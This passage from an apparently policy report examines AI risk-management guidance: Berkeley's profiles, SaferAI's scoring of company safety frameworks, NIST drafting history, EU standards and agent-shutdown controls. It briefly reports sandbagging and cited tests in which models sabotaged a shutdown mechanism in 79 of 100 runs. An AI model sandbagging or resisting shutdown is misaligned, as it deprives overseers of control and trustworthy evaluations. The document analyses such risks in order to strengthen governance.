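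Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they relied entirely on public information and applied the guidance as a third party after the models were built. A developer would use it while building the model. They still thought the exercise could illustrate what the steps mean for real systems.

All four models came out before the first full version of the profile in November 2023, so a "high" rating means that the developer was already doing something similar without the profile's influence. This is useful to a drafter, because a step that all four developers had fulfilled would be feasible but might add little. If none had fulfilled a step, it might be neglected or impractical, and the drafter could not tell which from the test.

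The drafters also did the rating themselves, already knowing what each step was supposed to mean. A stricter test would be to have two people who had no part in writing the profile use it to do the ratings from the same public documents. If one rated a step "high" and the other "low", the step's wording would probably need revising.

For version 1.1 of the profile, in January 2025, Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer models and published the results as a separate document. This time they tested a draft of the guidance, so they could correct a step before publishing it.

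It is hard to tell how much either test changed the text. The nine steps in version 1.1 are nearly the same as those the team listed in December 2023 and correspond to the same NIST subcategories. The team added nuclear weapons to the examples of misuse, and structured access and staged release to the examples of controls. Elsewhere, version 1.1 has more resources on red teaming and documentation, and more on risks such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The profile's list of changes doesn't link any of these changes to a retrospective test. The tests would have been more useful to other drafters if the team had recorded which ratings prompted which edits.

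### How SaferAI scored twelve companies

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the twelve companies that had kept this promise. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

The 65 criteria fall into four groups, one for each component of the framework by Campos and colleagues. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and the criteria within it have different weights. Scoring twelve companies on every criterion produces 780 scores.

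Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the criterion, 25% means it addresses the criterion partly and in little detail, and 50% means it takes a structured approach with important gaps. Only exemplary treatment scores 100%. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, along with suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all.

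This makes the scores easy to challenge, but they are less exact than they look. The main text gives Microsoft 50% for internal audit, while the appendix gives it 75%. The total for Anthropic, the leading company, is 34% in the main text and 35% in the appendix. A difference of a point or two between companies therefore means very little.

For example, to meet the scoring criterion on stated risk tolerance, a framework must clearly state a tolerance for each area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The tolerance can be described in words, for instance as a scenario. The table shows each company's score on this criterion beside its overall score.

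| Company | Overall score | Stated risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% |
| Median | 18% | 25% |

Meta scored highest because it listed catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area it covered, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but set no threshold for loss of control over an AI system. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

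A list of terrible outcomes is of little use as a risk tolerance unless the company also states what probability it would accept. On the two further criteria that cover this, no company scored above 10% for attaching probabilities to its scenarios, and all twelve scored zero for setting a tolerance that quantifies both severity and probability.

The criteria also concern whether a limit exists, not whether it is strict enough. A company that openly accepted a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths each year would meet all three criteria on stating a tolerance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well even if its thresholds were badly calibrated or its auditors lacked expertise.

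The scores are for version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), the August 2025 version of xAI's framework, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's (September 2025). Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026. As of December 2026, the table is more a record of what companies promised in 2025 than a current ranking.

Other assessments rank the companies differently because they measure other things. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence such as safety research and reports on individual models, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. In the SaferAI assessment, Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its framework contains more explicit promises.

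### What the peer ceiling shows

Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. They combined the highest scores using the usual weights. The table shows this calculation for the five criteria on risk tolerance.

| Criterion | Weight | Meta | Google DeepMind | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
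| States a tolerance, at least in words | About 26% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Adds probabilities | About 26% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Puts numbers on both severity and probability | About 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Consults the public or regulators about the tolerance | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Justifies accepting more risk than other industries do | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted total | | 22% | 4% | 23% |

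Most of the imaginary company's 23% comes from Meta, and one point comes from Google DeepMind. The same calculation for all 65 criteria gives an overall ceiling of 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%.

The ceiling is good evidence that companies can make stronger commitments. If a company objects that no developer could promise outside audits, a regulator can point to one that already has. The low median therefore reflects choices as well as technical difficulty. On some points, though, even the best companies offer no strong example. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse.

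This is weaker evidence that one company could carry out all these commitments together, since each might be feasible alone but not in combination. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that the team considered the leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because fewer people will check whether they keep them.

G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for having a risk committee of senior managers, while the next best score was 25%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Without G42's score on this criterion, the overall ceiling would fall by about one percentage point, so that score doesn't explain the gap. Taking the highest of twelve scores also tends to select overly generous ones, which makes the ceiling a little too high.

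None of this shows that the commitments work. Stelling and colleagues suggest that moving from the median to the ceiling could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk, which their assessment could not test. Companies may also break their promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. Other companies may do more than they publicly promise, in which case their scores would be too low.

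### Vague and weakened commitments

Many of the promises are as loosely worded as the recommendations that drafters try to avoid. For the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Nobody could show that xAI had broken this promise, because the company decides both whether the risks meet that description and whether to shut the system down.

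Some companies tie their commitments to their competitors' behaviour. In the version of its policy that the team scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. This is understandable for one company, but if several reason this way, each can use the others' weaker safeguards to justify lowering its own.

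Stelling and colleagues also compared versions where a company revised its framework during the assessment, and found commitments that had become weaker.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI | Promised that outsiders would test its safeguards | No such promise |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Named three councils responsible for oversight | "appropriate governance function" |
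| Google DeepMind | Said that it "will" update its safety case | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a danger threshold | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The change from "will" to "may" allows Google DeepMind not to revise its safety case when new evidence appears.

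A company may have good reasons for such changes. It may have chosen an early threshold badly, or improved its private procedures while simplifying the public text. But neither company explained its changes clearly, so outsiders can't tell whether they reflect learning or backsliding. Anthropic explained its changes better. Version 3 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, a large change, but the company published extensive reasons for it.

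The law may give developers another reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a company can't easily violate a promise that it "may" do something. Vagueness could be reasonable if a framework is mainly meant to help the company learn, since nobody yet knows which practices work best. But it is a serious fault in a document that regulators and the public are supposed to use to hold the company to account.

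### Do practitioners use the guidance?

Company documents contain little about the people who have to do the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies involving people who work on AI in companies. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025 on subjects including fairness, privacy, transparency and safety.

The review shows progress. Before about 2022, many developers had never heard of the tools that researchers showed them, and those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative. More recent studies describe specialised jobs, regular tests and internal rules. Some companies count good documentation towards staff performance targets. Two studies from 2024 report that practitioners are adapting high-level frameworks, including NIST's, and building them into their organisations' procedures.

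Comparisons over time are tricky because later studies may have recruited people more interested in AI ethics. Vaast partly avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

Applying the guidance is still difficult. More than 100 of the 161 papers report that guidelines, tools and policies are too abstract for practical work. In a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, Bughin found that companies struggled with published guidelines largely because the guidelines weren't tied to particular stages of development. More than 120 papers report that practitioners lack the necessary knowledge or training, and more than 120 report that their organisations give the work too little support. Better wording could make the guidance less abstract, but it can't give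 a team more time or staff.

People also misuse tools they have adopted. Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without knowing what each one meant, then used the results to justify calling a model fair. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists placed too much trust in charts meant to explain a model's behaviour, and used them to explain away suspicious results. In both cases, a checklist would record that the team had run the test. An auditor would also need to ask why the team chose that measure and what result would have changed its decision.

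The review is strongest on what practitioners say about their work. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, while only three observed and questioned people as they worked. Only nine included participants from Asia. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The Berkeley profile is mainly for these companies, so the review can't show how well they would apply the profile.

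### Fourteen requirements at one start-up

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) looks more closely at one small company, which makes AI products for training and supporting industrial workers. The company has about ten people in development and related roles. It already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the EU AI Act sets further duties for each system. Although the company's products did not count as high-risk under the Act, its managers wanted to prepare.

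Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, extracted 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, eight employees (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) spent 90 minutes on them. In small groups, they described what they already did about each requirement and proposed further steps. Then, as one group, they plotted the proposals by impact and effort. The researchers and the company's technology chief turned the results into a 12-month plan, with tasks in the system the developers used for their ordinary work.

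The developers reacted in three ways.

| Reaction | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement helps with something we want anyway. | Automatic logs of what the system does | The team installed a logging tool that also helped it trace errors customers reported. |
| We already do this. | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | An audit confirmed that the existing design was enough, and the team documented it. |
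| This adds work without improving the product. | Formal risk management and technical documentation | The team rated both as low in impact and high in effort. |

The third reaction is awkward for anyone who writes risk-management guidance. The developers looked for risks every day while debugging and reviewing code, but saw the formal process as something for auditors. They rated requirements highly when these helped users or made their own work easier, so they were not simply hostile to rules.

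A drafter can respond by showing developers what they gain from a practice. For example, a list of possible misuses that feeds into automated tests may catch a fault before a customer does, while the same list in a separate file is just paperwork. This won't work for every requirement, because some records exist so that outsiders can check a company that has reasons to hide its problems. Those records are worth keeping even if developers find them tedious.

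After the workshop, one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. The workshop also did not make the developers legal experts, and the governance officer still had to interpret the Act.

The study shows that a small team can turn legal requirements into specific tasks if someone translates the law first. But only eight people took part, and one researcher was also their colleague responsible for the subject, which may have made the participants' comments kinder. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed three of the resulting actions in detail, and they don't know whether the change in attitude will last once the team faces deadlines again.

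### What companies report about themselves

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects information from many more companies through a voluntary reporting scheme for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which is for organisations that develop advanced AI. The scheme's seven themes include risk evaluation, information security, and governance and incidents. Organisations published 25 reports in 2025. After the OECD simplified the form, it received another 31 between June and September 2026, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026).

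Several questions on the new form combine tick boxes with space for a description. This is a sensible design for testing recommendations, because the boxes show how many organisations report a practice and the descriptions show what they mean by it. For example, two companies may both tick "red teaming" when one means two days of testing by its own staff and the other means six weeks by outside specialists, a difference that a count of ticks would hide.

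Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues present the reports as evidence of how organisations put their commitments into practice. The reports are useful, but each organisation chooses whether to report and describes its own work. If 28 of the 31 ticked the box for a practice, a drafter could conclude that it is common among organisations willing to report, but could conclude nothing about the rest. A drafter who finds a promising description could ask the organisation for the underlying record, such as the test plan or the list of findings. The OECD will publish a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

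### Testing whether guidance works

Each of the four results has a different amount of evidence behind it.

| Result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People understand the guidance. | Partly tested. Many practitioners find guidance too abstract, though eight developers managed with help. |
| Developers follow it. | Tested most, but mainly through public documents and people's own accounts |
| They follow it well. | Tested for some fairness and explanation tools, often with poor results |
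| It reduces harm. | Not tested by the Berkeley ratings, the SaferAI scores or the start-up study |

Only two of the 161 papers in the review by Deng and colleagues used a controlled experiment, but an experiment on the misuse list would be fairly practical. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of product teams to receive the guidance, while the other half worked as usual. An outside red team, unaware of which teams had the guidance, would then look for serious misuses of each product. The researchers would count how many of those misuses each team had already found.

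Suppose teams working as usual find 50% of the misuses on average, and the guidance raises this to 65%. If results typically vary by about 20 percentage points from team to team, the experiment would need around 28 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A few large companies could together provide the 56 product teams.

Trying the guidance on real developers would test whether it helps teams find misuses, a step towards showing that it prevents harm. This would not work for guidance on company-wide decisions, such as whether to release a leading model, because only about a dozen companies make such decisions and each makes few of them. Researchers would instead have to study individual decisions closely, using records that the companies now keep private.

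## How recommendations are adopted and revised

The Berkeley team wrote to NIST four times while the agency was drafting its framework. The team answered the request for information in September 2021, then commented on the concept paper in January 2022, the initial draft in April and the second draft in September. It also released a paper with its own draft guidance in June 2022. NIST published the final framework in January 2023, so readers can compare what the team asked for with what the agency did.

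### What NIST kept and what it changed

Five researchers wrote the last letter, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). It is the easiest to trace because it quotes passages from the second draft and suggests new wording for many of them.

| Subject | Second draft, 2022 | UC Berkeley's request | Final framework, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to stop development | In some cases of the "highest risk", such as when catastrophic risks are present | Keep the passage. | NIST kept it, but for "unacceptable negative risk levels". |
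| Risks to measure (Measure 1.1) | The most significant ones | All identified risks | Risks listed under Map, starting with the most significant, plus a record of any left unmeasured |
| Risks to respond to (Manage 1.3) | The most significant ones | All identified risks | Risks "deemed high priority" |
| Uses of the system | A single "intended purpose" in several places | Plural terms, other beneficial uses, and misuse cases | "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses", but no misuse cases |
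| Safety testing | "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" | "The product to be deployed" | "The AI system to be deployed" |

The passage on stopping development matters most for catastrophic risk. The final version gives catastrophic risk as an example of an unacceptable level, which makes it harder for a company to set a risk tolerance that allows it. But NIST also changed the condition for resuming work, which now requires risks to be sufficiently "managed" rather than "mitigated". Under Manage 1.3, a company can respond to a risk by transferring or accepting it, so the new condition may be easier to meet.

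UC Berkeley defended the passage by showing that NIST already used the idea. The agency's Cybersecurity Framework refers to a catalogue of security controls, which refers to the 2012 guide on risk assessment. The impact scale in that guide includes a "catastrophic adverse effect". Other drafters could do the same, since an agency can more easily repeat something it has already published than adopt a new idea from outside.

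NIST did not adopt the impact rating scale that Barrett and colleagues proposed. The final Map 5.1 requires organisations to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact but includes no scale, so two companies can both comply and still rate the same impact differently. The February 2023 revision of the Berkeley paper refers readers working on Map 5.1 to the proposed scale, so it remains available as an optional supplement.

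It is hard to tell how much the letters changed the final text. NIST had mentioned catastrophic risks in its concept paper before the team commented on it, and the passage on stopping development was in the second draft before the September letter. That letter may have helped to keep the passage, and the earlier letters may have helped to put it there, but the dates don't establish either. The wording on safety testing matches the letters most closely, but any careful reader could have noticed that "deployed product" seemed to allow testing after release. Establishing the letters' influence would require NIST's record of how it handled each comment and a check of who else had asked for the same change.

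NIST later influenced Barrett and colleagues in turn. Their 2025 profile quotes NIST's passage on stopping development to support its step on risk tolerance.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

The NIST framework is voluntary, but a company that ignores it may have to explain why after an accident. Courts and insurers may treat use of the framework as part of due care, the care a reasonable company would take. Barrett and colleagues compare this with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST says organisations can use to produce "strong artifacts for demonstrating due care". They say only that courts may do this, and cite no AI case in which one has.

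Suppose victims of a phishing campaign sue the company with the email assistant. A dated misuse list showing that the company foresaw phishing would help its defence if the list also showed that it restricted who the assistant could email, but would help the victims if it showed that the company accepted the risk without giving a reason. Legislators can make companies less afraid to keep such records by offering them some protection. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

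Contracts can make a practice binding without a new law. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley group's 2026 profile for AI agents tells business customers to put safeguards for agents in their purchase contracts and to require sellers to disclose how autonomous a system is. A clinic buying the email assistant could require a yearly review of the misuse list in the contract, and the seller would breach the contract by missing one. Customers can also insist on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Such demands work best for customers with bargaining power, since a small business usually has to accept a large developer's standard terms.

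California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, requires companies that develop the models trained with the most computing power, and that have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't require any particular standard, but a voluntary practice becomes enforceable once a company commits to it in its framework. The company still chooses which practices to include and how firmly to word its commitments.

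The EU starts from binding duties and offers the Code of Practice as one way to meet them. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Official interpretation can make the Code more demanding in practice. In its October 2026 report on Commitment 8, the European Commission says that companies' safety frameworks must describe who holds each of the four risk responsibilities. A regulator can then compare that description with what the company does.

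A company gains the presumption of conformity described earlier only by following a harmonised standard, not by following the Code. A harmonised standard is a European standard requested by the Commission and cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not by then requested any for general-purpose models.

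### The European standards in December 2026

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. Partly because of the delay, the EU amended the AI Act in May 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

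One harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is finished. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The drafting committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft went out to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. In Germany the public could comment until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. If the committee meets that date, providers of hiring software will have about eight months to apply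 the standard before the rules take effect.

The draft fills some of the gaps that a comparison with medical devices reveals, with separate clauses on reasonably foreseeable misuse, the order of preference for controls, and the overall risk that remains. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the organisation itself. It leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to the provider, who must set objective criteria without any levels from the standard. After more than three years of work, the European drafters have taken roughly the same approach to risk tolerance as NIST did in 2023.

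CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure. An AI standard can skip the final vote if the comment stage ends in approval (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then saves the comments for the next version and starts on that version immediately after publication. If prEN 18228 takes this route, companies will get the standard sooner, but it will contain faults its drafters already know about.

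Outsiders can't easily follow how the EU's AI standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Without records of the process, outsiders can't tell which company or public-interest group proposed a clause, so influence is even harder to trace than it is for NIST's framework.

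### Revision as a procedure

Drafters can decide beforehand what will trigger a revision, since they will usually be late if they wait for complaints. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to do the same for risk assessments. One trigger could be an advance in AI that comes much earlier than anyone expected.

| Trigger | What to re-examine first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new capability | Assumptions about what the system can't do | The email assistant can now give tasks to other agents. |
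| An incident | Whether a practice covered the hazard, and whether anyone followed it | A phishing campaign gets past the limit on recipients. |
| A failed test | The wording, if people misread it, or the control, if it didn't work | Two teams follow the same text and produce very different misuse lists. |
| A changed law | Definitions, dates and references | The EU postpones its rules for high-risk systems. |

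After an incident, drafters should work out what failed before they change the text. If no recommendation covered the hazard, they should add one. If one did but the company ignored it, stricter wording may achieve nothing, and the remedy could be a contract term or an audit. If the company followed the recommendation and people were still harmed, the recommended practice is probably inadequate. Drafters who skip this step tend to add a new rule after every accident, so the document keeps growing.

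The re-examination should also cover related items. If an agent can now start other agents, the shutdown practice needs to change, and the misuse list, the impact ratings and any test that assumed a single agent may need to change too. Recording each recommendation's hazard and sources makes these connections easier to find.

The notes on version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile are a reasonable start on a change log. Barrett and colleagues list the risks they expanded and the matching NIST subcategories. Sandbagging, for example, now appears under Govern 2.1 and Map 5.1. They also explain that they changed their main term from "general purpose AI systems" to "GPAI/foundation models" because the profile had come to focus more on the models than on products built with them.

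To update its procedures, a company that had adopted version 1.0 of the recommendations would need a change-log entry that gives the old and new wording, the event that prompted the change and the evidence for it. The entry would also tell existing users what to redo and by when, and list any problems the drafters had left unsolved. SB 53 requires part of this from the companies it covers. They must review their frameworks at least once a year, and within 30 days of a material change they must publish the new version with a justification. A rule like that would have exposed some companies that weakened their commitments without explanation in 2025.

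### The case of AI agents

The Berkeley group published a separate profile for agents in February 2026, thirteen months after deferring them to its roadmap. According to PPC Land, the group acknowledges in the profile that many techniques for measuring risk remain underdeveloped, especially for deception and for behaviour that emerges when agents interact. The group seems to have decided that imperfect guidance was better than none while companies were releasing agents.

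The profile grades agents from L0, where a human controls everything, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at the top two levels need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles. Developers should test agents together as well as separately, because an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm in a group, for instance when one agent invents a fact and others act on it. Where developers can't see an agent's reasoning well enough, they should treat the agent as untrusted and rely on limits outside the model, such as a sandbox that prevents the agent from affecting the real world.

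The main published objection to the profile is Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (March 2026). It calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but argues that several of its controls are based on the assumption that the problem they are meant to solve doesn't exist.

The profile recommends that a human step in after a set period of unsupervised activity or a set number of calls to other software. If the limit is 100 calls and the agent sends a customer database to a stranger on call 12, the human steps in 88 calls too late. The post's author would require human approval before any sensitive action, regardless of the count.

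The author notes that the profile relies on shutdown even though it cites evidence of models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests. Stopping one agent also doesn't stop other agents to which it has already given tasks and passwords. Permissions have a similar problem, because the profile says an agent's scope can grow as it works but recommends controls that a company sets in advance.

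The point about checkpoints is partly unfair. As PPC Land describes it, the profile also recommends human approval before an agent communicates with outsiders, and checks on an agent's plan before it acts. A request outside the agent's permitted scope can also trigger a checkpoint before any harm occurs. A company that relied only on the number of calls would be following the profile badly.

The argument about shutdown is stronger. The profile calls for safeguards to stop agents from circumventing shutdown, but actionable guidance should specify what those safeguards are. The Stanford Law School post only partly solves this. It recommends its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, including a filter that blocks prohibited actions and a mechanism that isolates an agent after a stop. These are more specific, but the post offers no test showing that they withstand an agent that tries to get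 around them.

Drafters can still turn the objection into a better recommendation. A service outside the agents' control could issue every password and cancel all of them at once, including those that one agent has passed to another. An auditor could check this by giving the assistant a task that makes it start three other agents, pressing stop, and confirming that none of the four can still send an email. An invented log entry for the revision might read:

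The original recommendation was to provide a way to shut the agent down. The revised one is to provide a way to stop the agent and every agent it has started, and to test it before each release. This changed because, in a February test, two agents kept sending email after the main one had stopped. Current users should repeat the shutdown test before the next release. How to stop agents running on another company's computers is still unsolved.

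American officials have begun collecting advice on AI agents, much as NIST did for AI in general in 2021. Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use* mentions a January 2026 request for information, an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and a federal cybersecurity project on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. Officials could draw on both the new profile and the objections to it in that work.

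### What became of the ten-year aim

In 2022 the Berkeley team wanted its guidance to remain usable for ten years. Between June 2022 and February 2026 it published five documents: the original paper, a revision, two versions of the profile for general-purpose models, and the profile for agents. At that pace, about one every eleven months, the team would publish about eleven documents in ten years.

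The guidance's general advice has lasted much longer than its details. It still makes sense to look for misuse at every stage, keep a list, rate the impacts and track risks that nobody can measure, and this applies to agents as well as chatbots. But the 2022 paper's examples of cutting-edge systems, such as BERT and GPT-3, are now dated, and the US government has rescinded the order behind one of the 2025 profile's computing thresholds. The assumption that a developer can assess one model at a time also held up poorly once agents began working in groups.

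A numerical limit can become dangerous as AI agents change, even if its wording stays the same. If a rule allows 30 minutes of unsupervised work, an agent that takes 10 actions a minute can take 300 before a human checks on it. A later agent that takes 100 actions a minute can take 3,000. Limiting the number of actions instead would avoid this problem, although a single action may also do more harm as agents gain access to more powerful tools.

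Barrett and colleagues originally wanted guidance that people would be unlikely to use or misuse in ways that did net harm over ten years. This is a more modest criterion than being usable for ten years. An old text can meet it if readers know which parts to distrust. Drafters could therefore put the lasting procedure in the main document, and the thresholds, attack catalogues and lists of models in an annex with an expiry date. After that date, a company would have to confirm or replace each figure before relying on it.

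Revision matters more when recommendations have legal force, because a law can keep an old text in use. Under a standard rule in the European draft on risk management, a dated reference to another document covers only that edition, while an undated reference covers the latest one. The Texas defence works like an undated reference, since it refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. Updates then take effect without a new vote, but legislators give up control over what they have endorsed, and a later edition could be weaker. A dated reference lets them keep control, but the law may then protect companies that follow outdated advice. If the drafters have separated the lasting procedure from the figures, legislators can cite a fixed edition of the procedure and let the figures change.
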